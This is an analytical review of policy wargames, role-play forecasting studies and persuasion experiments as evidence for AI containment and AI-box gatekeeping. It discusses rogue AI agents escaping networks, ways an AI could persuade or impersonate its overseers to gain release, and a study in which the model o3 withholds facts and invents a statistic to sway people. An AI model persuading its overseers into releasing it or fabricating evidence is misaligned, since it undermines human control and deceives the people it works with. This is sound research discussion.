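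## Policy and crisis games in which nobody speaks for the AI

Other exercises have no AI player. Participants play governments, companies and officials, and the AI appears only as a technology that keeps improving or as a series of events the facilitator reports. Intelligence Rising, which grew out of the role-play Avin and colleagues described in 2020, simulates a race over several years to build advanced AI. In the RAND Corporation's "Day After" exercises, players take part in a single crisis meeting, and some players have held the jobs they are playing.

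### How Intelligence Rising works

Shahar Avin of Cambridge and two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute first tried the idea in July 2017. For two years the game had hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, so the outcome depended heavily on what Avin and colleagues call the facilitator's "world model". A larger group added structure to the game at a five-day workshop in 2019.

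In the structured game, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among AI projects. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and they can keep their research or policies secret. In the 2020 version, dice decided whether research succeeded, with one die for each unit of talent a team had assigned to the project.

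When the pandemic forced the game online, the designers simplified how technology works in it. AI now advances along two tracks, one for language and models of the world and the other for learning by trial and error. New applications bring "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce. The highest level is AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did, and the facilitator decides how safe that AI is. Unlike in the AI Futures exercise, no player then pursues the AI's goals.

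### What three facilitators remembered

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The rest were arranged by existing groups, including seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities, four AI companies and two insurance companies. At least 39 games included players who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance.

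The evidence comes from the memories of the game's three senior facilitators. The team encouraged them to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking how present eleven themes were, such as espionage and agreements between states. They completed forms for 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator a digest of their own forms. The three then separately listed the lessons they thought policymakers should hear, the recurring patterns, and how their own views had changed. In a final session led by Saeri, they grouped their answers and agreed on a label for each group.

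The facilitators recalled that governments usually reacted to problems instead of anticipating them, and that their policies soon became outdated. Companies tended to side with their own governments, which divided the world into an American and a Chinese bloc. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when a government imposed it, by nationalising a company or partnering with one. When teams did agree to slow down and focus on safety, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Teams sometimes used military force, mostly over Taiwan, but Taiwan did not usually decide the outcome.

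### How much a remembered pattern can prove

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. There were only three facilitators, and existing facilitators recruit new ones through their professional networks. All three helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they admit to "pushing narratives in particular directions", both explicitly and implicitly. They also compared notes between games, so their recollections are not independent.

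The sparse records make it hard to say how common any event was. Even if all 17 forms mentioned a broken agreement, the number of games with one could be anywhere from 17 to 43. The facilitators could also consult reports they had written for clients, but those existed for only about a quarter of the games. For the others they had to rely on memory, sometimes of events almost four years earlier, and they would presumably remember a game that ended in nuclear war better than one that ended uneventfully.

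The rules produce some of the patterns, a deeper problem that a complete record would not fix. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead and create trouble for governments unless governments act early. They then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. Players therefore seldom acted early, which is of some interest given how many of them knew the subject. But the result is weak evidence about how far real governments will fall behind, because a government team gets only two policy actions a turn, while a real government can do many things at once, though usually more slowly.

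Deception has a similar explanation. A team can hide its research just by telling the facilitator that it is secret, so cheating on an agreement is easy. In reality, hiding research would depend on whether other countries could detect a large data centre or recruit somebody who worked there.

The players may also have shared the designers' expectations. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth, in circles already interested in AI risk. Of the 35 games that were not fully remote, 21 took place in Britain and none in China, so the people playing the Chinese government were probably guessing how it would act. If British students expect Chinese companies to support their government, they will play them that way.

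The facilitators' changes of mind are even harder to interpret, because ChatGPT came out in the middle of the four years and people who had never played the game also changed their views about AI.

The facilitators' memories are better evidence for claims that something can happen. If one of them recalls a game in which a company signed a safety agreement and then continued the forbidden research under another name, anyone drafting a real agreement can check it for the same loophole. A catalogue of such cases from their 43 games would be more useful to a policymaker than a general statement that cooperation is hard.

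The team could strengthen its claims about patterns with fairly little extra work. An observer who did not help design the games could record events as they happen, using a list fixed in advance. The team could also compare facilitators, each of whom ran between 15 and 20 of the games. If agreements collapsed much more often under one facilitator than under the others, with similar groups of players, that facilitator would be part of the explanation.

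Avin and colleagues ended their early games by asking players to record any disagreements with the facilitator's rulings. They considered this crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases. Publishing those disagreements would show outsiders which parts of a story well-informed players found implausible.

### Why RAND uses games

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND (2025), has a more limited aim. Nobody has seen artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task, and experts do not agree on how to define it. Because its effects could be very large but are hard to foresee, the researchers expect the American government to make most of its AGI policy in response to crises. The government can still prepare for those crises, and a game can help when nobody yet knows which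 factors matter or how they affect one another.

The researchers therefore look for the questions players need answered, the capabilities they wish they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", that somebody ought to write beforehand. Girven, who works on the programme at RAND, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Like the bioterrorism game Dark Winter, a game with this goal only has to strain existing plans enough to expose their faults.

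### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator chaired the meeting as National Security Advisor. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation.

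In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the committee has to advise the President. In the second turn, a week later, an expert tells the players that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread through computer networks worldwide, and have begun to take over factories. The agents' motives are unknown.

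RAND designed the exercise for ten to 16 people, and between 11 and 14 took part in each run.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials, current or former | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Other government staff, current or former | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

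Two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience. Smith and colleagues do not break their findings down by type of player, so when they report that participants disagreed or did not know something, they may be describing the junior analysts in the third run rather than anyone who would be in the room during a real crisis.

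### Who did it, and what to do about it

In every run, the players' advice depended on who they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent any Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that preferably included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help within days to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it.

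Attribution predictably came up, because the designers had withheld the attacker's identity and listed attribution among the decisions to be made. The conflict between the responses is a more useful finding, and the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on the game. A government that wrongly blames China for an AI's attack may lose the partner it most needs. The players therefore asked for a faster way to trace AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

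The four groups soon found that they did not know how to do much of what they wanted to do. All of them tried to shut down the affected machines, but doubted that the government could do this selectively or coordinate it with the companies that make and run them. They wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but had no list of it, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's broad categories. In the second turn they wanted to attack the rogue AI but did not know how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, set up by both sides before the crisis.

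Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither reached agreement. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes would smash equipment needed for the recovery and could make the crisis worse. The four groups were unrepresentative, but they still show that informed people can disagree about this question, which would be better debated before an emergency.

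### When a missing plan is a real gap

A list like this needs checking, because the exercise was bound to produce one. The notetakers had instructions to look for missing capabilities and playbooks, including needs that the players only implied, and RAND's analysts then decided which of these mattered. Players who haven't heard of a plan may also conclude that none exists. Homeland Security may already have the list of infrastructure that the players wanted. If so, the committee just doesn't know about it, which is still worth fixing but much easier to fix.

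The players can also ask for things without giving up others. The report on Robot Insurgency lists seven main capabilities and five playbooks, with no budget that would make players choose among them. Intelligence Rising handles this better because a team with two policy actions a turn has to neglect something. RAND could borrow the idea by letting its players fund only two or three items from their list.

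Another improvement, proposed by Smith and colleagues, is to give future players some of the missing capabilities and see whether they cope better. If groups that can trace the attack within hours still can't agree on a response, faster attribution is less valuable than the first groups believed. This would test that belief in something closer to an experiment, provided that the groups were otherwise similar and the facilitator did not know which result to hope for.

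### More runs and other countries

The series has grown quickly. Its first report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI and an American company says it has already built one. By October 2025, Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. By 2026, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* put the number of simulations in the hundreds.

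Repeating a game helps to find gaps. If one group in four would notice a particular weakness, there is a 68% chance that it comes up at least once in four runs (1 − 0.75⁴), and a 94% chance in ten. In Robot Insurgency, players in only one of the four runs pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they were relying on to coordinate their response. RAND could easily have missed this if it had stopped after a run or two. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) used ten runs and 119 participants for a scenario about a virus designed with AI.

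But more runs won't correct a bias in the format. Shenk and colleagues' main finding is that the players' recommendations "consistently hinged on the judgments they made about key issues". Smith and colleagues had reported the same thing about Robot Insurgency in almost the same words. Every exercise is set up to look for key issues, so this finding was more or less certain.

The European exercises give a better reason to believe that a gap is real than a wish list from analysts does, because they show what senior officials did during a game. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one scenario run in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers each time. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly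 backed the company that made it. Because no one had agreed in advance when such attacks become a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

The officials also had no independent way to assess how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on its developer. American players in both Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency had asked for something similar, the ability to analyse AI systems quickly. The agreement across countries and scenarios is encouraging, but the same organisation designed all three exercises, and the reports on the two American ones share some authors.

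*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five tabletop exercises with interviews and a literature review to study how businesses and civil society could help manage AI risks. This seems the right way to use games, because when a game suggests that a plan is missing, an interview with the person responsible can quickly establish whether it exists.

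### An AI that never speaks

None of these exercises can test whether an AI would persuade its overseers, because no AI in them tries to. Players in Intelligence Rising bargain with one another, but the AI they are building never makes them an offer. The rogue agents in Robot Insurgency do not communicate at all. A committee that decides to fight them does so without hearing any argument against it, so its decision, like a gatekeeper's promise to keep an AI in its box, is weak evidence of how it would respond to an AI that argued back.

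The Robot Insurgency players disliked the AI's silence and wanted to understand its goals and how to communicate with it. That is sensible, but it means that overseers in a crisis may themselves open the channel through which an AI could persuade them. The exercise ended before the players had to decide what to say to the AI or whether to believe its reply.

The games also suggest other possible routes for persuasion. European officials who depend on a developer's account of its own model could be misled by the developer, or by the model if the developer relies on it for the assessment. In every run of Robot Insurgency, some players thought that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, which would mean the committee took advice from one AI system while fighting another. An AI that had compromised the phone lines might also be able to impersonate someone the committee trusts.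 RAND's players did not test any of these routes, but overseers could use them to identify specific things to protect.

RAND could learn more by adding a third turn in which the AI contacts the players. Half of the groups would talk with it, and the other half would read the same offer in a written briefing. If the groups that talked with the AI accepted its terms much more often, the conversation, not the terms, would explain the difference. RAND has already run hundreds of games, so it could probably recruit enough groups. Each group would also decide as a committee, as Yudkowsky once suggested for the AI-box game.

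## How well role-play has predicted real decisions

RAND's players decided how to fight a rogue AI, but nobody can check whether a real committee would decide the same way. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and Kesten Green, then at Victoria University of Wellington, tested role-play on more ordinary conflicts. They had people act out real strikes, takeovers and disputes, then compared the players' decisions with what actually happened. The designers of Intelligence Rising cite this work in support of role-play.

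### A deal with a supermarket

In 1961 the American manufacturer Philco wanted to sell household appliances through a supermarket chain. Customers would pay in monthly instalments, with a discount equal to 5% of their grocery bills, and Philco and the supermarket would split the cost. Philco needed to know whether the supermarket would agree.

*Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) describes how the experimenters turned this into a game. They disguised the companies but kept the important facts. Two people played Philco's side and two played the supermarket's. The players read about their roles before the situation, because people interpret the same facts differently once they have a side. After 20 minutes of preparation, they met at a table, supposedly at the supermarket's headquarters, and negotiated until they agreed or ran out of time. The result, which each player recorded separately as acceptance,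 acceptance of a limited version, or rejection, served as the forecast.

Other people read about the conflict and picked the decision they thought most likely. Only 3% of them expected the supermarket to accept the full plan. The role-players accepted it 75% of the time, and the real supermarket had accepted it too. Armstrong adds that the partnership turned out badly.

This conflict is probably the most like an AI-box game of any in these experiments, because one side wants a "yes" and the other is free to refuse. People who only read about the offer greatly underestimated how often it would succeed. But the supermarket had something to gain and had never vowed to refuse, so its acceptance is weak evidence of how a determined gatekeeper would respond.

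### Results from eight conflicts

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) combined Armstrong's results with new ones to cover six conflicts. Unaided judges, mostly students, correctly predicted the decision in 28% of 207 forecasts, about as often as they would have by guessing. Twenty-one game theorists, experts in the mathematics of strategic choice, were right in 37% of 99 forecasts, and role-players, also mostly students, in 64% of 158. These percentages give each conflict equal weight.

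Some commentators suggested that other conflicts might suit game theorists better. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) added three conflicts of the kinds game theorists had tried to predict and dropped one of the original six.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
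| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Philco approaches the supermarket | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A telephone company resists a takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers at a steel company argue over new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
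| Iraq and Syria near war over river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The role-players did best in every conflict. Game theorists who had more experience or spent longer on the task were no more accurate than the others. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 audience members to guess how accurate each group had been. The audience members expected the game theorists to do better, typically guessing 50% for them and 40% for the role-players.

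Combining several role-plays of the same conflict improved predictions further. The most common outcome matched the real decision in seven of the eight cases, compared with three for the game theorists. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, with half of the groups reading a different description of the same situation in case the wording affects the result. Kwa's two scenarios about an AI pause were each played once, which is far short of that.

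### Acting compared with imagining

To test whether the role-players did well only because they had read about the roles, Armstrong gave the role descriptions to 48 pairs of people and asked them to discuss the situation from the decision-makers' point of view before predicting the outcome. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who knew nothing about the roles.

In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) used nine conflicts to test how well people predict a party's decision by imagining themselves in its position. The 103 students were right 33% of the time and the 27 naval postgraduates, whom the study counted as experts, 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

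People can also be poor judges of what a role would lead them to do. The conflict that Green left out in 2005 was over Panalba, an Upjohn drug that American regulators wanted off the market after medical scientists unanimously recommended withdrawing it. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, 2% said they would keep marketing the drug and fight the ban. But when 83 groups played Upjohn's board, 76% made that choice, as the real company had, and none withdrew the drug.

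In a separate study of the Panalba case that Armstrong describes, 44 people imagined being a board member who could not attend the meeting and sent in a vote instead. Of these, 39% voted to withdraw the drug, but when participants met as boards, none of the boards did so. Meeting seems to have made people less cautious, which suggests that a committee may not be a safer gatekeeper than one person. The case resembles that of an AI company deciding whether to withdraw a profitable model that outside experts consider dangerous. However, Armstrong admits to inventing some details to make the case more extreme, so a real board might have better reasons to hesitate before withdrawing a product.

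People who defend the AI box rely on the same kind of imagination when they predict that a gatekeeper would refuse to release the AI. Their prediction may still be right, but acting out the game is probably a better test of it.

Players know that a game isn't real, and Armstrong's review includes two experiments that show how much this might matter. In one, some juries believed that a university would use their verdict in a disciplinary case, while mock juries knew that theirs would have no effect. One of the 12 "real" juries found the defendant guilty, and none of the mock juries did. In the other, 30 people acted out Milgram's obedience study, and 80% obeyed to the end, compared with 65% of Milgram's participants, who thought they were giving real electric shocks. Psychology students Milgram had asked to predict the result expected 1%.

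So acting out the situation predicted people's real behaviour far better than imagining it did. If anything, acting overstated obedience, as sceptics of the AI-box game would expect. With only 30 players, though, chance could explain the gap. Nobody in either experiment thought they might cause a catastrophe, so the results can't show how a gatekeeper who did think so would behave.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

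Eight conflicts are too few to estimate the role-players' average accuracy precisely. If they were a random sample of such conflicts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 79%.

Some of the individual figures are also less reliable than they look. Knowledge at Wharton reports that 352 people role-played five of the conflicts. The steel and nurses games used 280 of them, which leaves 72 people for the other 36 forecasts, or two per forecast. Since each of the other games had four players, Armstrong apparently counted each one twice, once for each side. If so, the 60% for the football players' dispute is based on five games.

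The choice of cases may have favoured role-play. Armstrong concedes that researchers tend to pick interesting conflicts, which may be the ones with endings that surprise experts. In three of the eight conflicts the unaided judges did worse than guessing, as one would expect if the endings were unusual. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) tested for this bias by comparing easy conflicts with hard ones, and found that role-play reduced errors by about half in both. Surprising endings can't fully explain role-play's advantage, because role-players also did better than the judges on the nurses' strike and the water dispute, which the judges found easiest.

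The players chose from a list of possible decisions. For six of the eight conflicts, the list was compiled after the real outcome was known, so it included the right answer. An unfamiliar crisis may be hard to predict because nobody has thought of what will actually happen.

Scoring against a list can also mislead. In the football dispute, Green counted only a long strike as correct, so the game theorists scored 29% even though 88% of them expected a strike of some length. Armstrong describes the role-players' 60% as the share of role-plays that "led to a strike". If that means a strike of any length, the game theorists did better on this conflict. The case's one real strength is that a Philadelphia newspaper printed Armstrong's prediction in July 1982, well before the players walked out.

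Panalba was the only conflict in which game theorists predicted the decision more accurately than role-players, by 84% to 76%. Armstrong argued in 2002 for excluding it because nobody had played the regulators or the patients, so opposing sides did not interact. This was consistent with advice he had published in 2001, but he excluded it after seeing the results. The exclusion lowered the game theorists' average from 37% to 28% and the role-players' from 64% to 61%.

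Green and Armstrong both expected role-play to do well, and Armstrong called for somebody who believed in game theory to repeat the work. In 2005 Green could find no comparable tests except his own and Armstrong's, and the study of imagined roles was also theirs. There may also be easier ways to improve on unaided judgement. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, reports 45% accuracy for forecasters who systematically compared each conflict with similar past cases. That method is hard to use when there are no similar past cases, as with a superhuman AI.

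The advantage of acting out roles over imagining them is large and consistent enough to take seriously. The 62% accuracy figure is a much less dependable guide to the next conflict, since accuracy ranged from 29% to 90% even among these eight conflicts.

### Repeating a game under controlled conditions

Military wargamers seldom have a known outcome to check their games against. In one famous success story, recalled in lecture slides by Reddie (2024), Admiral Nimitz said that the US Navy had foreseen Japan's Second World War tactics in its games, except for the kamikaze attacks. But people who play enough games will predict many things, including many that never happen, so judging how useful the Navy's games were as forecasts would also require counting the failed predictions.

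In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) argue that a game played only once can't show which of its features produced the result, because there is no second version to compare it with. They also warn that the facilitators' rulings may favour a conclusion the sponsor wants.

*Next-generation wargames* (Reddie and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) proposed treating wargames as experiments, using online games to collect data on human decisions from large numbers of players. Researchers randomly assign players to two versions of a game that differ in a single respect, run each version many times, and record every move. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a game built this way. Three fictional countries trade, negotiate and fight, and each possible action has a fixed cost and effect. Players have low-yield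 nuclear weapons in only some of the games. Thousands of people have played, and Goldblum and Reddie report some support for the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely.

Letchford and colleagues had to keep SIGNAL simple enough to isolate a cause, which made it less realistic. They acknowledge that it lacks the immersion of a tactical wargame and the professional policymakers who attend many tabletop exercises. Repeated play can show that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely in the game, but not whether they would do so in a war.

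The same approach would improve AI-box games. An organiser could take the compulsory delay, an idea drawn from SoundLogic's regrets, and impose it on a randomly chosen half of the gatekeepers. If far fewer of them than of the other half went through with the release, that would be good evidence that the delay works against a human persuader, whatever the true release rate is.

### What carries over to AI containment

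Green and Armstrong's results are most relevant to the human decisions in an AI crisis. They support using role-play to predict whether two governments would agree to a pause, or whether a company would give in to a regulator. They lend less support to large exercises. Washington and Lee University has held mock conventions since 1908 to predict whom an American party will nominate for president, with participants representing many states and interest groups. In the 12 contests up to 1984 that also had opinion polls, the conventions and the polls were each right eight times. The AI Futures exercise has about a dozen players, which puts it between such a convention and a negotiation over appliances in size.

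No similar evidence supports having a person play the AI. A student can stand in for a supermarket executive because both are people and respond to an offer in much the same way. Armstrong found little evidence that the choice of players matters much, but all the evidence concerned people playing other people. If a human player writes unrealistic messages for the AI, the gatekeeper's replies will also be a poor guide to real decisions, even if the gatekeeper behaves exactly as a real one would.

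These experiments would also not be accurate enough for containment. They tested whether role-players could identify the right outcome from a handful of possibilities, but a laboratory that relies on its gatekeepers needs to know about rare failures. An AI that persuades a gatekeeper to release it once in a hundred conversations would soon escape. Even if all ten of the games Armstrong recommends ended without a release, the true release rate could still be as high as 26%.

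Above all, nobody can check a game about a superhuman AI against a real decision, because no government or gatekeeper has yet faced one. Researchers could at least test role-play on decisions people are already making about AI. Before a government rules on whether a company may release a model, for example, ten groups could act out the negotiation, and the organisers could publish the result in advance, as Armstrong did with the football strike. After a few dozen such cases, we would know how far to trust role-play about AI policy, though still not about an AI that argues for its own release.

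## Role-played persuasion compared with real changes of belief

The gatekeeper in an AI-box game is also playing a part, which might make them easier or harder to persuade than someone acting on their own convictions. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran almost the same persuasion task on a computer program, on people playing a part and on people with their own views.

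### Winning by leaving facts out

In the task, a persuader and a target exchange messages about three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect three outcomes, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader wants the target to choose a particular proposal and knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five.

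In this example, adapted from Moore and colleagues, the target wants more of all three things. Asterisks mark the effects the target doesn't know about.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect | Rises* | No effect |
| B | No effect | Rises* | Rises* |
| C | Falls* | No effect | Rises |

The target starts out preferring C, the only proposal that seems to improve anything. The persuader wants A. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and that C makes models less safe, the target will prefer A. But if the persuader also reveals what B does, the target will choose B, which is the best of the three. The persuader therefore has to share two of the missing facts and withhold the other two, using true statements to steer the target away from the best choice.

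In some games, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted. In others, the persuader had to ask or guess. Revealing facts at random would rarely work. After n random facts, with repeats allowed, the chance of having revealed both helpful facts and neither harmful one is (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]. The first part is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts, and the part in square brackets is the chance of then revealing both helpful ones among the other seven. The overall chance peaks at about 7.5%, after six facts.

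### One task, three kinds of target

Moore and colleagues compared 124 human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The first target was a program that chose whichever proposal best fitted its assigned preferences. It answered questions truthfully but gave information only when asked. It accepted every fact it received as true and ignored all other arguments.

The second experiment recruited 152 people as persuaders and targets. The targets played a role in which they were told what to want, and they earned a dollar whenever they made the best choice by that standard. In the third experiment, with 79 people, the targets filled in a survey about what they really wanted and then acted on their own views.

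| Target | Persuader | Success when hidden | Success when shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% (about 200 games) | 65% (about 200) |
| Program | People | 29% (202) | 22% (199) |
| Role-players | o3 | 51% (43) | 66% (35) |
| Role-players | People | 34% (44) | 35% (62) |
| People with their own views | o3 | 43% (23) | 94% (18) |
| People with their own views | People | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |

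When the program's knowledge and preferences were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It revealed 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for the human persuaders, and asked fewer questions, which is a poor approach when two of the facts are harmful. Yet o3 won about half of its games against role-players when their knowledge and preferences were hidden. Under that condition, it also did better than the human persuaders against both kinds of human target, though chance could explain both differences. When o3 could see the target's knowledge and preferences, it clearly beat the human persuaders in all three experiments.

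A laboratory that had tested o3 only on the program, with the program's preferences hidden, would have concluded that the model was very poor at persuasion. AI-box games have the same problem, because a player's record depends on the gatekeepers as well as the player's skill. Tuxedage won release in two of five games, but might have won none or all five against other gatekeepers.

Using models in place of people as the targets of persuasion can also give misleading results. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), researchers tried to persuade real and simulated people to behave in more environmentally friendly ways. The simulated people's intentions shifted considerably more than the real people's.

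Moore and colleagues designed their task to test whether a model can work out what someone thinks and use that to plan what to say. They conclude that o3 showed no sign of this ability but could persuade people without it. They admit that o3 may have failed against the program for other reasons, such as difficulty planning several steps ahead or a partner that gave it little feedback. Either way, an AI that understands its keeper poorly may still be able to persuade them.

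### Why the role-players gave way

To find out what had persuaded the role-players, Moore and colleagues calculated how the program would have chosen after receiving the same facts. In the hidden games, o3 persuaded 51% of the role-players, but its messages would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%. In a check of 74 messages, the software that picked out the facts missed 8 of the 34 messages that contained one. But even if such errors had hidden half of the wins against the program, the true figure would be only about 4%.

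The role-players never chose worse than the program would have. They made the same choice in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20%, and a better one in 19%. The way they handled ties partly explains these results. When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with the one it had preferred first, whereas a person could choose the one the persuader wanted without losing anything.

The role-players were also more cooperative in conversation. They volunteered what they wanted or asked questions that revealed it, so o3 averaged only 0.4 questions in each hidden game, compared with 4.7 against the program. The role-players' instructions encouraged this cooperation with the line, "You should listen to the other player to help make your choice."

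An AI-box gatekeeper has no such instruction, but may still follow conversational habits such as answering questions and explaining refusals. The AI player learns from each explanation what to work on, so Tuxedage's advice to ask questions instead of defending a position makes sense.

Moore and colleagues point out that cooperativeness can't be the whole explanation. If the targets had only helped the persuaders choose the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the program too. The role-players must also have responded to rhetoric, which the program ignored. In some conversations, o3 tried to change what the target cared about instead of what they knew.

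o3 also made up evidence. In an exchange about school meals, it warned a role-player that the rival menu would lead to 15–20% food waste, although the game specifies only whether each outcome rises or falls, not by how much. The role-player could not check the figure and gave in. Alexei guarded against the same problem in his AI-box game by deciding the facts himself.

A gatekeeper who behaved like the program would not be safe either. The program resisted o3 when its knowledge and preferences were hidden, but o3 won 65% of the games in which they were visible. An AI that had read its gatekeeper's messages might also know what the gatekeeper knows and wants. The program was vulnerable because it accepted what it was told and never asked for information the persuader had left out. An opposing debater could have told it about proposal B.

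### Role-players and people with their own views

Across the hidden and shown games combined, o3 persuaded 58% of role-players and 66% of people acting on their own views. Human persuaders succeeded with 35% and 45%, respectively. The differences between role-players and people acting on their own views could be due to chance, but neither suggests that role-players are easier to persuade. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that people give way in games only because they are pretending.

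The comparison between role-played persuasion and real changes of belief doesn't count for much, because the third experiment measured people's own views poorly. Moore and colleagues kept only the games in which the target's first choice, made before any messages, matched what the target wanted. This check removed 182 of the 366 completed games in the role-play experiment, so in about half of them the role-player had misunderstood their part or the proposals before anyone tried to persuade them.

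In the third experiment, the check that people's choices matched their survey answers removed 224 of 370 games, or 61%. Someone choosing at random among three proposals would fail it about 67% of the time, so the survey predicted choices only slightly better than chance. Many people may have had no firm view to change.

The exclusions also left very few games for some comparisons. The 94% success rate for o3 comes from 17 wins in 18 games, after the check removed 65 others. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to almost 100%, and that assumes the 18 games were independent. When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back, o3 still beat the human persuaders, but there was no longer clear evidence that seeing what the target knew and wanted helped it.

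The objection that nothing is at stake in AI-box games applies here too, because no real policy depended on anybody's choice. Also, o3 is an old model by late 2026, and newer ones can out-persuade even experts, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

### Targets who have been warned

Unlike an AI-box gatekeeper, the targets were not warned to resist persuasion or told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

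A warning can make people harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss political questions with a model that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short notice saying that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Their views shifted about half as much as the views of people who read no notice. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no detectable further difference.

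The warning may have reduced real persuasion by more than half. The model usually argued against the participant's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if no one has argued with them. A warning can't prevent that part of the shift.

Moore and colleagues' success rates are therefore probably higher than they would be against a forewarned gatekeeper, but people were still persuaded a good deal after the warning. The warning also concerned political opinions, and it might work better or worse for someone whose job is to refuse one specific request.

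Role-play may offer some protection against persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play a language model in training, choosing its next words and learning which answers earn rewards. Participants then faced an AI persuader in three scenarios, including a request for money. Their odds of giving in were 42% lower than those of people who had watched a video on the history of AI. With 274 participants, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Staff who guard an AI might benefit from playing the AI, even if the game's outcome is weak evidence about real systems.

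### Imagined refusals and real requests

*The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019) provides the clearest comparison of hypothetical and real compliance, although it did not involve AI. Sommers and Bohns wanted to know whether judges underestimate the pressure people feel when police ask to search them. An experimenter asked 103 students to unlock their phones and hand them over to be taken out of the room while the experimenter "check[ed] for some things", and 97% did so. Another 100 students in the same laboratory imagined the same experimenter making the request, and only 28% said they would comply.

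In a second study, the experimenter told some students that they had the right to refuse and would still be paid. Of those who actually faced the request, 83% complied, compared with 90% of those who had not been told this, a difference that could be due to chance. Among students who only imagined the request, 30% and 12% said they would comply. Sommers and Bohns argue that people comply for social reasons, so telling them their rights does little to help. The political warning may have worked better because it informed people about the persuader's motives.

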